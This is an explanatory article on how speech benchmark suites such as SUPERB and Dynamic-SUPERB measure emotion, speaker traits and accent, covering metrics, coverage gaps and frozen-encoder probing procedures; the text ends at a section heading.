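# Speech benchmark suites and the testing of emotion, speaker traits and accent in speech models

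## What speech carries beyond words, and how suites of tests measure it

A speech benchmark suite tests one speech model on a range of tasks, from transcribing a recording to recognising the speaker's emotion. Suites exist because a model that does well on one task may do badly on another, and because nobody can compare two models fairly when each laboratory picks its own recordings. *SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021) has ten tasks, and many later suites follow its design. Nine of the ten concern the words, their meaning or the identity of the speaker, and one concerns emotion. A high score on such a suite is evidence of broad ability with speech, but less clearly evidence that a model recognises emotion, age, gender or accent.

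### Words and voice

A hotel guest can say "I really love this place!" with delight on arrival, then say it in a flat, slow voice after finding the shower broken and mean the opposite. The transcripts would be identical. Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, use this sentence as an example of possible sarcasm that the text alone cannot settle.

They also estimated how much the voice adds. They trained some classifiers on recordings and others on transcripts of the same sentences, all to predict the same label, and computed the mutual information between label and input:

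I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the input, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, which the classifier's error on unseen data approximates. Both are measured in bits, and a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty. For sarcasm in television comedies and emotion in podcasts, the recordings carried more than ten times as much information about the label as the transcripts. For whether a sentence was a question, the ratio was only 2.4, since English word order marks most questions. The voice alone contributes the difference between the recording's information and the transcript's, which was 0.20 bits for sarcasm, 0.46 for emotion and 0.38 for questions.

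The tenfold ratio is probably too high for ordinary conversation, because the text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and saw one sentence without its context. A stronger text model given the preceding dialogue would predict these labels better from the words. The recordings removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about sarcasm and emotion, so these labels are hard to predict even with the voice.

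### Paralinguistic information, speaker traits and prosody

Paralinguistic information is what a voice conveys beyond the words: emotion, attitude, speaker traits and accent. In *Paralinguistics in Speech and Language* (2013), Schuller, Steidl and colleagues sort it by how long it lasts. Age, gender and dialect are long-term traits, emotions are short-term states, and sleepiness or drunkenness falls in between. The time scale matters for test design because researchers commonly judge emotion from a single utterance, but a judgement about health from one utterance is likely to be inaccurate, according to *Paralinguistic speech processing*, a textbook chapter from Aalto University.

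Speaker identity is who the speaker is. Speaker traits are properties that many people share, such as age and gender, and that a listener or a program can estimate from the voice. Schuller and colleagues treat identity as a set of traits, but the two need different tests because a system can match two recordings of the same woman without producing a usable estimate of her age. Accent is a way of pronouncing a language that reflects where the speaker grew up or which language they learned first.

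Papers define "paralinguistic" differently. SUPERB puts only emotion recognition in this category. de Seyssel and Dhekane (2025), in *Which Evaluation for Which Model?*, use the term only for how something is said and put accent with speaker identity in a separate category, "indexical". *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), which presents a speech language model, counts emotion, gender, age and accent as four paralinguistic tasks and averages them. Two "paralinguistic scores" may therefore have almost nothing in common, so it helps to check first which tasks went into each.

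Prosody is the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech. It overlaps with paralinguistic information because a voice conveys much of its emotion through pitch and timing, but prosody also does purely linguistic work. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *On the Utility of Self-Supervised Models for Prosody-Related Tasks*, distinguish three functions:

- The paralinguistic function is to mark who is speaking and what they feel. The relevant settings of the voice, such as a frightened caller's high pitch, stay fairly stable over many utterances, and a few syllables are often enough to notice them.
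- The phonological function is to tell syllables and words apart. Mandarin does this with tones, and English does it with stress, as in "a record" and "to record". The cue sits on the syllable it marks.
- The pragmatic function is to manage a conversation and signal intent, stance or attitude. The patterns last from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds and align only loosely with the words.

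Sentence stress is a clear example of the pragmatic function. *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) contains recordings of sentences such as "I didn't take your book" with the stress in different places. Stress on "book" implies that the speaker took something else. Human listeners chose the intended meaning from two options 92.6% of the time, whereas someone reading only the text could only guess.

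The boundaries are loose, because attitude belongs to the pragmatic function in this scheme and also to paralinguistic information in the broad sense. Much of accent lies in how a speaker forms vowels and consonants, so a good result on a prosody test is weak evidence about accent.

### Encoders, speech language models and cascades

A speech encoder is a neural network that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers. HuBERT, a common encoder, produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds of sound. Most of the encoders that suites compare are self-supervised, meaning that they train on unlabelled recordings, for example by predicting hidden stretches of audio. An encoder doesn't label emotions itself, so to test it on emotion, researchers usually freeze its weights and train a prediction head, a small network that maps the vectors to labels such as "angry" or "sad".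 If a head with a single linear layer succeeds, the vectors already held the information in an accessible form, because a network that small could hardly do complex processing of its own.

A speech language model takes a recording and an instruction, such as "How does the speaker feel?", and answers in text or, in some models, in speech. Usually, an encoder turns the recording into vectors, a projector converts these into a form that the language model accepts, and the language model, which serves as the decoder, generates the answer. The tester scores the answer without training anything.

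A head on an encoder thus measures whether information is present, while an answer measures whether the whole system uses it, and the two results can differ widely. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of four people speaking the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, whispering and laughing. Linear classifiers identified the style from the encoders' vectors 82 to 85% of the time, even for a speaker absent from the training data. Guessing would give 14%. The researchers then asked three speech language models to describe the tone. The answers matched the style in 19.7% of cases for Qwen2-Audio, 22.6% for Chroma-4B and 53.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni. For "Go to hell!", Chroma-4B answered "angry" in all seven styles, including the whisper and the laugh.

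Some of this gap comes from the scoring. The classifiers learned the seven styles from labelled examples, while the language models had only a prompt. Qwen2.5-Omni described one sad recording as "sleepy", which is reasonable for slow, low-energy speech but counts as an error. The scoring cannot explain Qwen2-Audio's result, because that model's answers hardly changed with the style.

In a cascade, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a separate, text-only language model answers from it. *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue systems, points out that emotion, prosody and speaking rate therefore cannot influence the language model. However someone says "I really love this place!", the model receives the same five words. This makes a cascade a useful baseline, because its score on an emotion test depends only on the words.

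Cascades can score respectably on emotion recognition. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared them with speech language models on MELD, a set of 2,610 utterances from the television series *Friends* with seven emotion labels. A cascade of the speech recogniser Whisper and the language model Qwen2.5-7B reached 51.8%. Three speech language models with downloadable weights scored 43.6%, 39.8% and 30.2%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an older model, scored 51.9%. But *AzeroS* (2026) reports that models with direct access to the audio beat cascades on another benchmark, AIR-Bench.

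The test material is the most likely explanation. The wording of scripted comedy conveys some of the emotion, and a system can also raise its score by guessing the most common label. A cascade has little useful information when the answer depends on tone or speaking style. Answering a question about the voice from the words alone is a lexical shortcut, and readers cannot detect it from an accuracy figure alone.

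### Tasks, datasets and metrics

A task is a question the model must answer about each recording, such as which of four emotions the speaker expresses. A dataset supplies the recordings and the correct answers, and a metric turns the model's answers into a number. SUPERB's emotion task uses the IEMOCAP dataset, with the labels neutral, happy, sad and angry, and measures accuracy. A suite tests the same model on several such tasks. Five metrics are common.

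- Word error rate measures transcription. It is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a model transcribes "I really love this place" as "I really loved this", it makes one substitution and one deletion in five words, a rate of 40%. Lower is better.
- Phone error rate applies the same count to speech sounds. A model that outputs the sounds of "cap" for "cat" gets one sound in three wrong, a rate of 33%.
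- Accuracy is the share of correct answers, so 65 correct labels in 100 recordings give 65%. It needs a comparison with guessing. If 80 of the 100 recordings are neutral, a system that always answers "neutral" scores 80%.
- Equal error rate measures speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. The system gives each pair a similarity score and accepts pairs above a threshold. The metric is the error rate at the threshold where wrong rejections and wrong acceptances are equally frequent. If that threshold rejects 5 of 100 same-speaker pairs and accepts 50 of 1,000 different-speaker pairs, the rate is 5%.
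- Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation, compares two orderings of the same models. It runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical).

When no two models tie, the formula for Spearman's ρ is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The five encoders with the lowest word error rate in the 2021 results of Yang and colleagues serve as an example.

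| Encoder | Word error rate (%) | Emotion accuracy (%) | Speaker verification, equal error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Large | 3.62 | 67.62 | 5.98 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 3.75 | 65.64 | 5.65 |
| HuBERT Base | 6.42 | 64.92 | 5.11 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 6.43 | 63.43 | 6.02 |
| DeCoAR 2.0 | 13.02 | 62.47 | 7.16 |

The five models rank in the same order on transcription and emotion, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1. Two encoders swap places between emotion and speaker verification. HuBERT Large is first on emotion and third on verification, while HuBERT Base is third on emotion and first on verification. Σd² is then 4 + 4 = 8, and ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and a single swap can change ρ substantially.

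Two tasks can also have a perfect ρ when the gains on them differ greatly. Between DeCoAR 2.0 and HuBERT Large, the word error rate falls by 72%, while the share of wrong emotion labels falls by about 14%, from 37.5% to 32.4%.

### What a higher score might mean

Someone choosing a speech model to detect anger in customer calls, or to work equally well across accents, will usually find scores on a benchmark suite before finding a test of either ability. They need to know what a higher score implies about how well a model handles emotion, speaker traits and accent.

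A suite's average score can hide a decline on one task. Suppose a suite averages ten tasks, one of them emotion recognition. If nine tasks improve by five points each and emotion accuracy drops by ten, the average still rises by 3.5 points. If paralinguistic scores tend to rise and fall with the rest, such cases will be rare and the average will be a fair guide. Rank correlations across many models can help show whether they do, but not where a suite has no relevant task. None of SUPERB's original ten tasks requires a model to identify a speaker's age, gender or accent.

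## Checking what a suite covers

Many tasks in a suite can depend on the same cue, so the number of tasks is a poor guide to what the suite measures. To audit a suite, a tester lists every pair of task and dataset, notes which cue the correct answer depends on, and counts the pairs for each cue. Six cues cover most speech suites: words, speaker identity, speaker traits, accent, emotion and other prosody. Large suites also need categories for non-verbal sounds, such as coughs and laughter, and for the recording itself, such as background noise.

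The tester marks each task according to its correct answer, whatever else the recordings contain. If a reader with a perfect transcript and no recording could answer, the task needs only the words. Models may be able to guess the answers to emotion tasks from the words, so the tester marks these tasks as emotion and notes the risk.

### SUPERB, task by task

Yang and colleagues sorted the ten tasks of 2021 under four headings. The last column of the table gives the cue.

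| Task | Heading | What the model must do | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme recognition | Content | Transcribe the speech sounds | Words |
| Speech recognition | Content | Transcribe the words | Words |
| Keyword spotting | Content | Pick out one of ten keywords | Words |
| Query by example | Content | Find a spoken phrase in a set of recordings | Words |
| Speaker identification | Speaker | Name the speaker from a fixed list | Speaker identity |
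| Speaker verification | Speaker | Decide whether two recordings share a speaker | Speaker identity |
| Speaker diarization | Speaker | Mark who speaks when | Speaker identity |
| Intent classification | Semantics | Identify the action, object and location in a command | Words |
| Slot filling | Semantics | Extract details, such as a destination, from a request | Words |
| Emotion recognition | Paralinguistics | Choose neutral, happy, sad or angry | Emotion |

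Four of the ten tasks need the voice, three for the speaker's identity and one for emotion.

SUPERB's emotion task uses only IEMOCAP, a small dataset. The data statistics in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of SUPERB, add up to 5,531 emotion recordings, or seven hours. Speaker identification has 318 hours for training alone.

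SUPERB includes accented speech in its slot-filling task. The recordings are synthetic, and Yang and colleagues trained on the voices with US accents and tested on the others. The task measures whether a model extracts the same details whatever the accent, so a model could score highly without being able to tell one accent from another.

*SUPERB-SG* (Tsai, Chang and colleagues, 2022) added five tasks to provide harder tests of meaning and speech generation: speech translation, transcription of other languages and spontaneous speech, voice conversion, speech separation and noise removal. None requires a model to recognise anything paralinguistic. Voice conversion comes closest, since it can in principle change accent or emotion, but the SUPERB version changes only the speaker. The combined suite has fifteen tasks and still only one on emotion, so the paralinguistic share fell from 10% to about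 7%.

### Why the designers chose these tasks

Yang and colleagues set three principles for SUPERB in 2021: established test procedures, public datasets and little labelled training data. In their 2024 paper, they add that they chose from the tasks on which researchers most often reported results at Interspeech 2020, a large conference on speech research. Researchers usually test phoneme recognition on the TIMIT corpus, but it is not free, so the SUPERB team used the audiobook collection LibriSpeech to keep the data public and gave up comparison with earlier results.

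These are good reasons if the aim is a test that anyone can repeat. The drawback is that the suite reflects the field's priorities in 2020, when transcription and speaker recognition had many established procedures and accent recognition had few. Common Voice, a public collection that Tsai and colleagues used for transcription in Spanish, Mandarin and Arabic, also has labels for age, gender and accent, and later researchers built tests of all three from it. A shortage of open data therefore cannot fully explain what the suite leaves out.

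A second check is whether the test data resembles the speech the encoders were trained on. In a footnote to the 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues concede that the encoders trained mostly on clean English audiobooks, each read by one person, with little variation in prosody or speaker identity, and they call their evaluation "slightly biased towards the pre-training data distribution". Phoneme recognition, speech recognition, diarization and speech separation all use LibriSpeech or mixtures made from it. Many of the encoders also trained on LibriSpeech, so these four tasks favour them in a way that emotion recognition does not.

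Pretraining data can be made more varied, but emotional speech is scarce even then. For *LeBenchmark 2.0*, Parcollet, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) collected French speech for pretraining and deliberately included regional accents, spontaneous conversation and acted emotion. The acted emotional speech came to 29 hours, or 0.2% of their largest collection of about 14,500 hours. The share is this small because most of the speech they added later was read aloud or came from professional speakers.

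### How the suites compare

NOSS, the "non-semantic speech benchmark", is older than SUPERB and took the opposite approach. *Towards Learning a Universal Non-Semantic Representation of Speech* (2020) introduced it without speech recognition or phone classification, on the grounds that these tasks need detail finer than a second. Yang and colleagues pointed to this omission when they presented SUPERB. NOSS concentrates on the voice, but without a transcription task it cannot show whether a model that transcribes well also recognises emotion.

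Other suites widened the range of languages or sounds. ML-SUPERB covers 143 languages but at first tested only transcription and language identification. LeBenchmark 2.0 has six tasks in French, one of them emotion recognition. HEAR tests encoders on many kinds of sound, including music and environmental sounds such as birdsong. Dynamic-SUPERB and AIR-Bench test models that follow instructions. FMSU-Bench, from *Towards Fine-Grained Multi-Dimensional Speech Understanding* (2026), is the most detailed of the recent suites and sorts its questions into 14 dimensions.

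| Suite | Scope | Emotion | Age or gender | Accent | Non-verbal vocal sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOSS (2020) | Speaker, language, emotion and other tasks; no transcription | Yes | No | No | No |
| SUPERB (2021) | 10 tasks | Yes | No | No | No |
| SUPERB with SUPERB-SG (2022) | 15 tasks | Yes | No | No | No |
| HEAR (2022) | 19 tasks, including music and other sounds | Yes | No | No | Vocal imitations of sounds |
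| ML-SUPERB (2023) | Transcription and language identification, 143 languages | No | No | No | No |
| LeBenchmark 2.0 (2023) | 6 tasks, French | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dynamic-SUPERB (2023, expanded 2024) | 55, then 180 tasks, including music and other sounds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AIR-Bench (2024) | 19 basic tasks, including music and other sounds | Yes | Yes | No | Not among its paralinguistic tasks |
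| FMSU-Bench (2026) | 14 dimensions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for Dynamic-SUPERB describe the 2024 version.

A suite's coverage depends largely on the type of model it tests. The first six suites in the table are for encoders, and none of them tests age, gender or accent. All three suites for models that follow instructions test age and gender, and two of them test accent. This is likely because each new task takes more resources in an encoder suite. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2* that an encoder suite needs a specialised model for each task, so every addition increases the resources needed to run it. A speech language model needs only a new question for each task. Anyone choosing an encoder for accent recognition will have to find a separate test or build one.

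Other suites from the past year or so also show the shift towards testing the voice. *HPSU* (2025) has questions on age, gender, accent, the main emotion, its intensity and whether it changes during the recording. Models came close to human listeners on gender but fell well short on questions that require inference about the situation. An entry of "speaker traits: yes" in a coverage table may therefore refer mainly to gender, which is the easiest trait.

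*SEA-SpeechBench* (2026) tests age, emotion and gender in Southeast Asian settings, which most earlier suites do not cover. It scores age by macro-F1, which averages the scores for each age group so that rare groups count as much as common ones. It also shows that the language of the instructions is part of coverage. On the same Tamil recordings, the smaller version of MERaLiON2, a regional model, scored 30.3 with English instructions and 15.1 with instructions in a Southeast Asian language. GPT-4o Audio, an older OpenAI model, scored 27.3 with English instructions and 32.8 with the Southeast Asian ones. A single age score for Tamil would hide how much the results depend on the language of the instructions.

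### Counting the tasks in Dynamic-SUPERB

Suite totals are hard to compare because designers count differently. *Dynamic-SUPERB* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a task, such as speaker verification, from an instance, which is a task paired with one dataset. Its 55 instances come from 33 tasks and 22 datasets. Seven instances fall under paralinguistics, and 19 concern noise and other damage to the recording.

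Most of the 180 "tasks" in the 2024 version are also pairs of a task and a dataset. Noise detection appears eight times, once for each combination of two speech collections and four kinds of noise. The appendix lists 57 entries on music and other sounds, which leaves 123 on speech.

| Speech domain in Phase-2 | Entries | Entries on emotion, attitude, traits or accent |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 30 | 0 |
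| Phonetics, phonology and prosody | 23 | 1 (accent) |
| Spoken language understanding | 20 | 1 (sarcasm) |
| Speech enhancement | 18 | 0 |
| Speaker and language | 12 | 2 (age, gender) |
| Paralinguistics | 11 | 6 (emotion) |
| Safety and security | 7 | 0 |
| Speech, voice and hearing disorders | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 123 | 10 |

The ten entries make up just under 6% of the 180, a smaller share than SUPERB's one in ten. Counting stuttering and voice disorders as speaker traits raises the total to 12. Eight further entries test other prosody, such as stress, Mandarin tone changes and the fluency of second-language English speakers. Eighteen cover noise and echo.

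Phase-2 is a much better source of evidence on the voice than SUPERB, because it has several emotion tasks and at least one each for age, gender and accent. But a plain average over all its tasks would give these abilities less weight than SUPERB's average gives to emotion. The tasks came from an open call between March and July 2024. Researchers proposed more than 140 and the organisers accepted over 120, so the mix reflects what contributors had available.

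Many papers report only part of a large suite. Huang and colleagues offer a reduced set of core tasks from SUPERB, HEAR and the music suite MARBLE for quick experiments. The set has two emotion tasks and none on age, gender or accent, and its SUPERB emotion task uses RAVDESS instead of IEMOCAP. A tester therefore has to check which tasks a reported score covers, since there may be far fewer than in the full suite.

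### Category names that change

SUPERB listed its emotion task under "paralinguistics" in 2021. Tsai and colleagues called the same task "prosodic" in 2022, and the 2024 paper lists it under "prosody". The dataset, the four labels, the metric and the type of prediction head stayed the same. A "prosody" score from SUPERB is therefore an emotion score, with no direct test of stress, phrasing or intonation.

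Phase-2 lists paralinguistic information under several headings. Emotion is under paralinguistics; accent is under phonetics, phonology and prosody; age and gender are under speaker and language; and sarcasm is under spoken language understanding. Recordings from the television series *Friends* are used for emotion recognition under paralinguistics and for sentiment analysis under spoken language understanding.

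The paralinguistics score in Phase-2 therefore leaves out accent and speaker traits. Its other five entries are vocal events such as coughs and screams. A model that got better at detecting coughs would raise its score even if it lost all ability to tell accents apart. Huang and colleagues modelled their headings on the sessions of Interspeech and the subject categories of a signal-processing society, which helps specialists find tasks but is less helpful to someone who wants one number for everything a voice conveys beyond the words.

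Researchers may also overlook existing tests that are scattered under different headings. In 2026, *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* found no convenient accent benchmark and built one from 1,000 Common Voice recordings, each with four answer options. Phase-2 already had an accent task, but not in the domain where someone seeking paralinguistic tests would look first.

When two papers report "paralinguistic" averages over different tasks, the tester can recompute both averages over the tasks they share if the papers publish scores for each task.

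### Which kind of test suits which kind of model

A suite can cover the right cue and still be unsuitable for a given model. De Seyssel and Dhekane classify speech evaluations along three axes: the aspect of speech a test measures, the capabilities a model needs to take it, and what the procedure requires, such as labelled data or human listeners. Emotion shows why the axes are separate, because each kind of model needs a different emotion test.

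- An encoder needs a trained head, as in SUPERB and LeBenchmark. The tester must have labelled recordings for the training, and the result depends partly on the training set-up.
- A speech language model can take a test made up of questions, such as AIR-Bench or MMAU, a set of multiple-choice questions about audio. The wording of the question affects the score.
- A model that produces speech needs a judge for its output. Codec-SUPERB, for example, runs an emotion recogniser on regenerated speech, and the judge's own errors and biases then enter the score. *ParaS2S* (2025) and *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) go further and test whether a spoken reply suits the way the user spoke.
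- A model that assigns probabilities to sequences of sound can compare two versions of a recording. ProsAudit checks whether the model finds a sentence with natural prosody more probable than one with misplaced pauses or other faults. This needs neither a trained head nor an instruction, but it has less to do with naming an emotion.

This scheme also helps to find gaps. de Seyssel and Dhekane conclude that there are many tests of words and sound quality but few systematic tests of paralinguistic information, particularly for speech language models and models that generate speech. The only separate entry for accent in their catalogue is "accent diversity", which measures how varied the accents in generated speech are. There is no separate entry for recognising a speaker's accent, age or gender. They present the catalogue as a selection, not a complete list, and HPSU and FMSU-Bench have since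 filled part of the gap for speech language models.

The scheme has no axis for language, which its designers acknowledge as a limitation, since most datasets and scoring tools are for English. A tester who needs another language should add a language column to the audit. The audit would then show that ML-SUPERB covers many languages but not emotion, and that LeBenchmark covers emotion only in French.

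de Seyssel and Dhekane argue that a comparison between two models is meaningful only if both have the capabilities the test requires and go through comparable procedures. Emotion scores under the SUPERB name show how easily this goes wrong. HuBERT Large, an encoder, reached 67.6% in 2021, and Huang and colleagues report 75.8% for the speech language model Qwen2-Audio on "SUPERB Emotion Recognition". HuBERT had a trained head and IEMOCAP recordings, while Qwen2-Audio had an instruction and RAVDESS recordings. The eight-point difference is no evidence that Qwen2-Audio recognises emotion better.

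## Testing a frozen speech encoder

HuBERT Large's 67.6% on emotion depends on the test procedure as well as the encoder. The tester decides how to combine the encoder's layers, what kind of prediction head to train and how to split the recordings. Each choice can change the score by several points, and some change which encoder ranks first.

### The SUPERB procedure on emotion

SUPERB fixes most of these choices, so that a difference in score should come from the encoder. For emotion, the steps are as follows.

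1. Freeze the encoder and run every recording through it.
2. Keep the output of all layers. HuBERT Base has 12 transformer layers, each of which turns one sequence of vectors into another. For the stretch of sound at time t, layer l produces a vector h_t^l of 768 numbers (1,024 in the Large models).
3. Combine the layers into one vector per time step with a weighted sum, h̃_t = Σ α^l h_t^l, where α^l ≥ 0 and Σ α^l = 1. There is one weight per layer, and training sets the weights together with the prediction head. Each task has its own set.
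4. Average over time, r = (1/T) Σ h̃_t, where T is the number of time steps. A recording of 4.5 seconds yields about 225 vectors, and the average reduces them to one.
5. Train one linear layer on r. It computes a score for each of the four emotions, and the highest score wins. With 768 inputs, the layer has 768 × 4 + 4 = 3,076 parameters.
6. Repeat the training with learning rates from 1e-1 to 1e-7 and keep the best. The learning rate is the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights.
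7. Repeat for five folds and average the accuracies. IEMOCAP has five recording sessions with two actors each, and each fold holds out one session for testing.

Seven learning rates and five folds require 35 short training runs per encoder. The published description omits some details. For example, *Extracting Speaker and Emotion Information from Self-Supervised Speech Models via Channel-Wise Correlations* (Stafylakis, Mošner and colleagues, 2022) reports that the toolkit's speaker identification head first reduces each vector to 256 numbers with another linear layer. Only a plain average separates the two linear layers, so they can compute nothing that a single one cannot. The extra layer therefore matters little in principle, but the code is a safer guide than the description for reproducing a score.

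The first fold has 3,556 utterances for training, 890 for validation and 1,085 for testing. The validation utterances are a fifth of those outside the test session, so they come from the same eight actors as the training data. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, warn that validating on the training speakers tends to favour settings that suit those speakers but may do worse on new ones. The test score is still fair because the test actors are new. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024) avoids this problem by training on three pairs of actors, validating on a fourth and testing on the fifth.

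A split that puts test speakers in the training data inflates the score. *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems* (Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues, 2023) collects published IEMOCAP results with and without this overlap. One system built on HuBERT reached 79.6% with random splits and 73.0% with different speakers in training and testing, and a second fell from 81.0% to 74.2%.

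Keeping training and test speakers separate may not be enough, because the actors in different sessions performed some of the same scripts. *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features* (2024) compared three ways of making the folds. A text-based system scored too high unless the test scripts were new as well as the speakers. Holding out the scripts made little difference for an audio-based system. However, an encoder's vectors also carry information about the words, so a head that relies on it could still gain from familiar scripts.

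### Why the encoder stays frozen

Researchers freeze the encoder mainly because fine-tuning it takes more hardware. Yang and colleagues report that the official recipe for fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 Large, which updates all the encoder's weights, needs four to eight graphics processors. Few academic groups could afford that for 15 tasks. With a frozen encoder, each task needs only one.

Freezing also makes it easier to attribute a result to the encoder. Fine-tuning changes the encoder during the test, so a high score may reflect a good fine-tuning recipe. When every encoder is frozen and uses the same small head, a difference in score is more likely to come from how pretraining shaped the encoder's output vectors.

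Fine-tuning usually gives higher scores than freezing the encoder. In the results that Antoniou and colleagues collected, a fine-tuned HuBERT reached 73.0%, 5.4 points above the frozen HuBERT Large in SUPERB. The fine-tuned system used ten folds, each holding out one speaker, which gave it more training data per fold. Another system in the collection gained 1.8 points when it switched from five folds to ten, so perhaps two of the 5.4 points come from the number of folds and not from fine-tuning.

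Whether to test an encoder frozen or fine-tuned should depend on its intended use. Stafylakis and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a separate encoder for each task is impractical for systems that must perform several tasks in real time, and frozen testing suits such systems. Someone who plans to fine-tune an encoder for one task should compare fine-tuned encoders, because the frozen ranking may not carry over.

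### Which layers hold the information

Before SUPERB, researchers commonly tested only an encoder's last layer. Yang and colleagues ran both versions on eight encoders. The table shows four, including the older APC and wav2vec.

| Encoder | Emotion, last layer (%) | Emotion, weighted sum (%) | Speaker identification, last layer (%) | Speaker identification, weighted sum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
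| APC | 58.84 | 59.33 | 59.79 | 60.42 |
| wav2vec | 58.17 | 59.79 | 44.88 | 56.56 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 56.93 | 63.43 | 45.62 | 75.18 |
| HuBERT Base | 62.94 | 64.92 | 64.84 | 81.42 |

On emotion, wav2vec 2.0 Base ranked sixth of the eight models when tested with its last layer and second with a weighted sum of its layers. Someone who tested only the last layer would have chosen the older wav2vec over wav2vec 2.0.

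The last layers of wav2vec 2.0 Base are unusually poor. In *InsideSSL*, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) measured how evenly each layer's vectors spread over the available dimensions. In most encoders the spread declined only slightly with depth, but in wav2vec 2.0 Base it collapsed near the end, almost to the level of a plain spectrogram (a chart of the energy at each pitch over time). A linear head can extract little from vectors confined to a few dimensions. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda suggest that the cause may be the pretraining step that converts sound into discrete units, but they do not rule out other explanations.

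Yang and colleagues also trained heads on single layers, testing only every second layer to save computing time. Low layers were best for removing noise, middle layers for speaker identity, somewhat higher ones for emotion, and the upper layers for phonemes. The best single layer sometimes beat the weighted sum, as it did for wav2vec 2.0 Large on emotion. The weighted sum remains the default because it needs only one round of training.

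In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) found a less regular pattern in 11 encoders. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on the output of each encoder layer.

| Property | Best layer, 12-layer encoders | Best layer, 24-layer encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0–1 | 1–3 |
| Speaker identity | 0–3 | 3–4, but 19 for wav2vec 2.0 Large |
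| Emotion | 7–11 | 9–15 |
| Speaking tempo | 8–11 | 15–24 |

Layer 0 is the output of the convolutional network that precedes the transformer layers. Speaker identity peaked earlier here than in SUPERB, and in several larger encoders it dipped in the middle layers and recovered in late ones. Emotion again peaked later than speaker identity, but its accuracy varied little from layer to layer, so the exact location of the peak means little.

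The emotion figures in this study should be treated with caution. The best validation accuracies ranged from 91.7% to 95.7%, but at least 84% of the corpus is labelled "neutral", because only 16% of it comes from emotional speech collections. A classifier could also do well by recognising which collection a recording came from. The test set has 200 utterances, so each one changes accuracy by half a percentage point.

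Some prosodic cues may not be concentrated in any particular layer. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on every layer of HuBERT Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base at successive stages of pretraining. Pitch and word stress were available from the earliest stages and barely shifted between layers, whereas phoneme identity emerged during pretraining and, in HuBERT, settled in the upper-middle layers.

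The learned weights α^l do not reliably show which layer is best. Yang and colleagues compared the weights with the accuracy of each layer on its own and found rank correlations of 0.371 for emotion, 0.494 for speaker identification and 0.393 for phoneme recognition. For voice conversion the correlation was −0.693, so the layers with larger weights tended to do worse.

One reason is that layers differ in scale. In several Large encoders, the values in the last layer are tiny, and training compensates by giving that layer a very large weight even where it holds little useful information. The correlations above were low even though Yang and colleagues had first put all layers on the same scale. To find out which layers hold emotion information, a tester has to train a head on each layer separately.

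### Learning rate and pooling

Skipping the learning-rate search can reverse a ranking. Yang and colleagues give an example from speaker identification.

| Learning rate | wav2vec 2.0 Base (%) | HuBERT Base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-1 | Training failed | 81.42 |
| 1e-2 | 74.28 | 81.01 |
| 1e-3 | 75.18 | 70.09 |
| 1e-4 (toolkit default) | 66.72 | 67.37 |

At the default learning rate, the two encoders score nearly the same. At 1e-3, wav2vec 2.0 Base leads by five points, but with the best rate for each, HuBERT Base leads by six. The emotion task may be less sensitive to the learning rate, but a tester can't know that without running the search. The rate should be chosen on the validation data, because choosing it on the test data makes the result too optimistic.

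Averaging over time also discards how much the vectors vary during an utterance, so a voice that swings between loud and quiet can have the same average as a steady one. Stafylakis and colleagues kept the SUPERB rules but replaced the plain average. One alternative records the standard deviation of each dimension alongside the average. Another, correlation pooling, records which dimensions rise and fall together.

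| Pooling method | HuBERT Large, emotion (%) | WavLM Large, emotion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60.46 | 66.73 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 68.57 | 69.86 |
| Correlation | 68.21 | 71.43 |

WavLM is an encoder similar to HuBERT, but its pretraining adds noise and overlapping speech. Its lead over HuBERT shrinks from 6.3 points to 1.3 when the head receives the standard deviation as well as the average. Much of the gap therefore came from using the average alone, which suits WavLM better. Stafylakis and colleagues tested on only one session, so each figure has a margin of error of almost three points. This makes the smaller gaps in the table uncertain, but not HuBERT's gain of eight points.

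### Larger prediction heads

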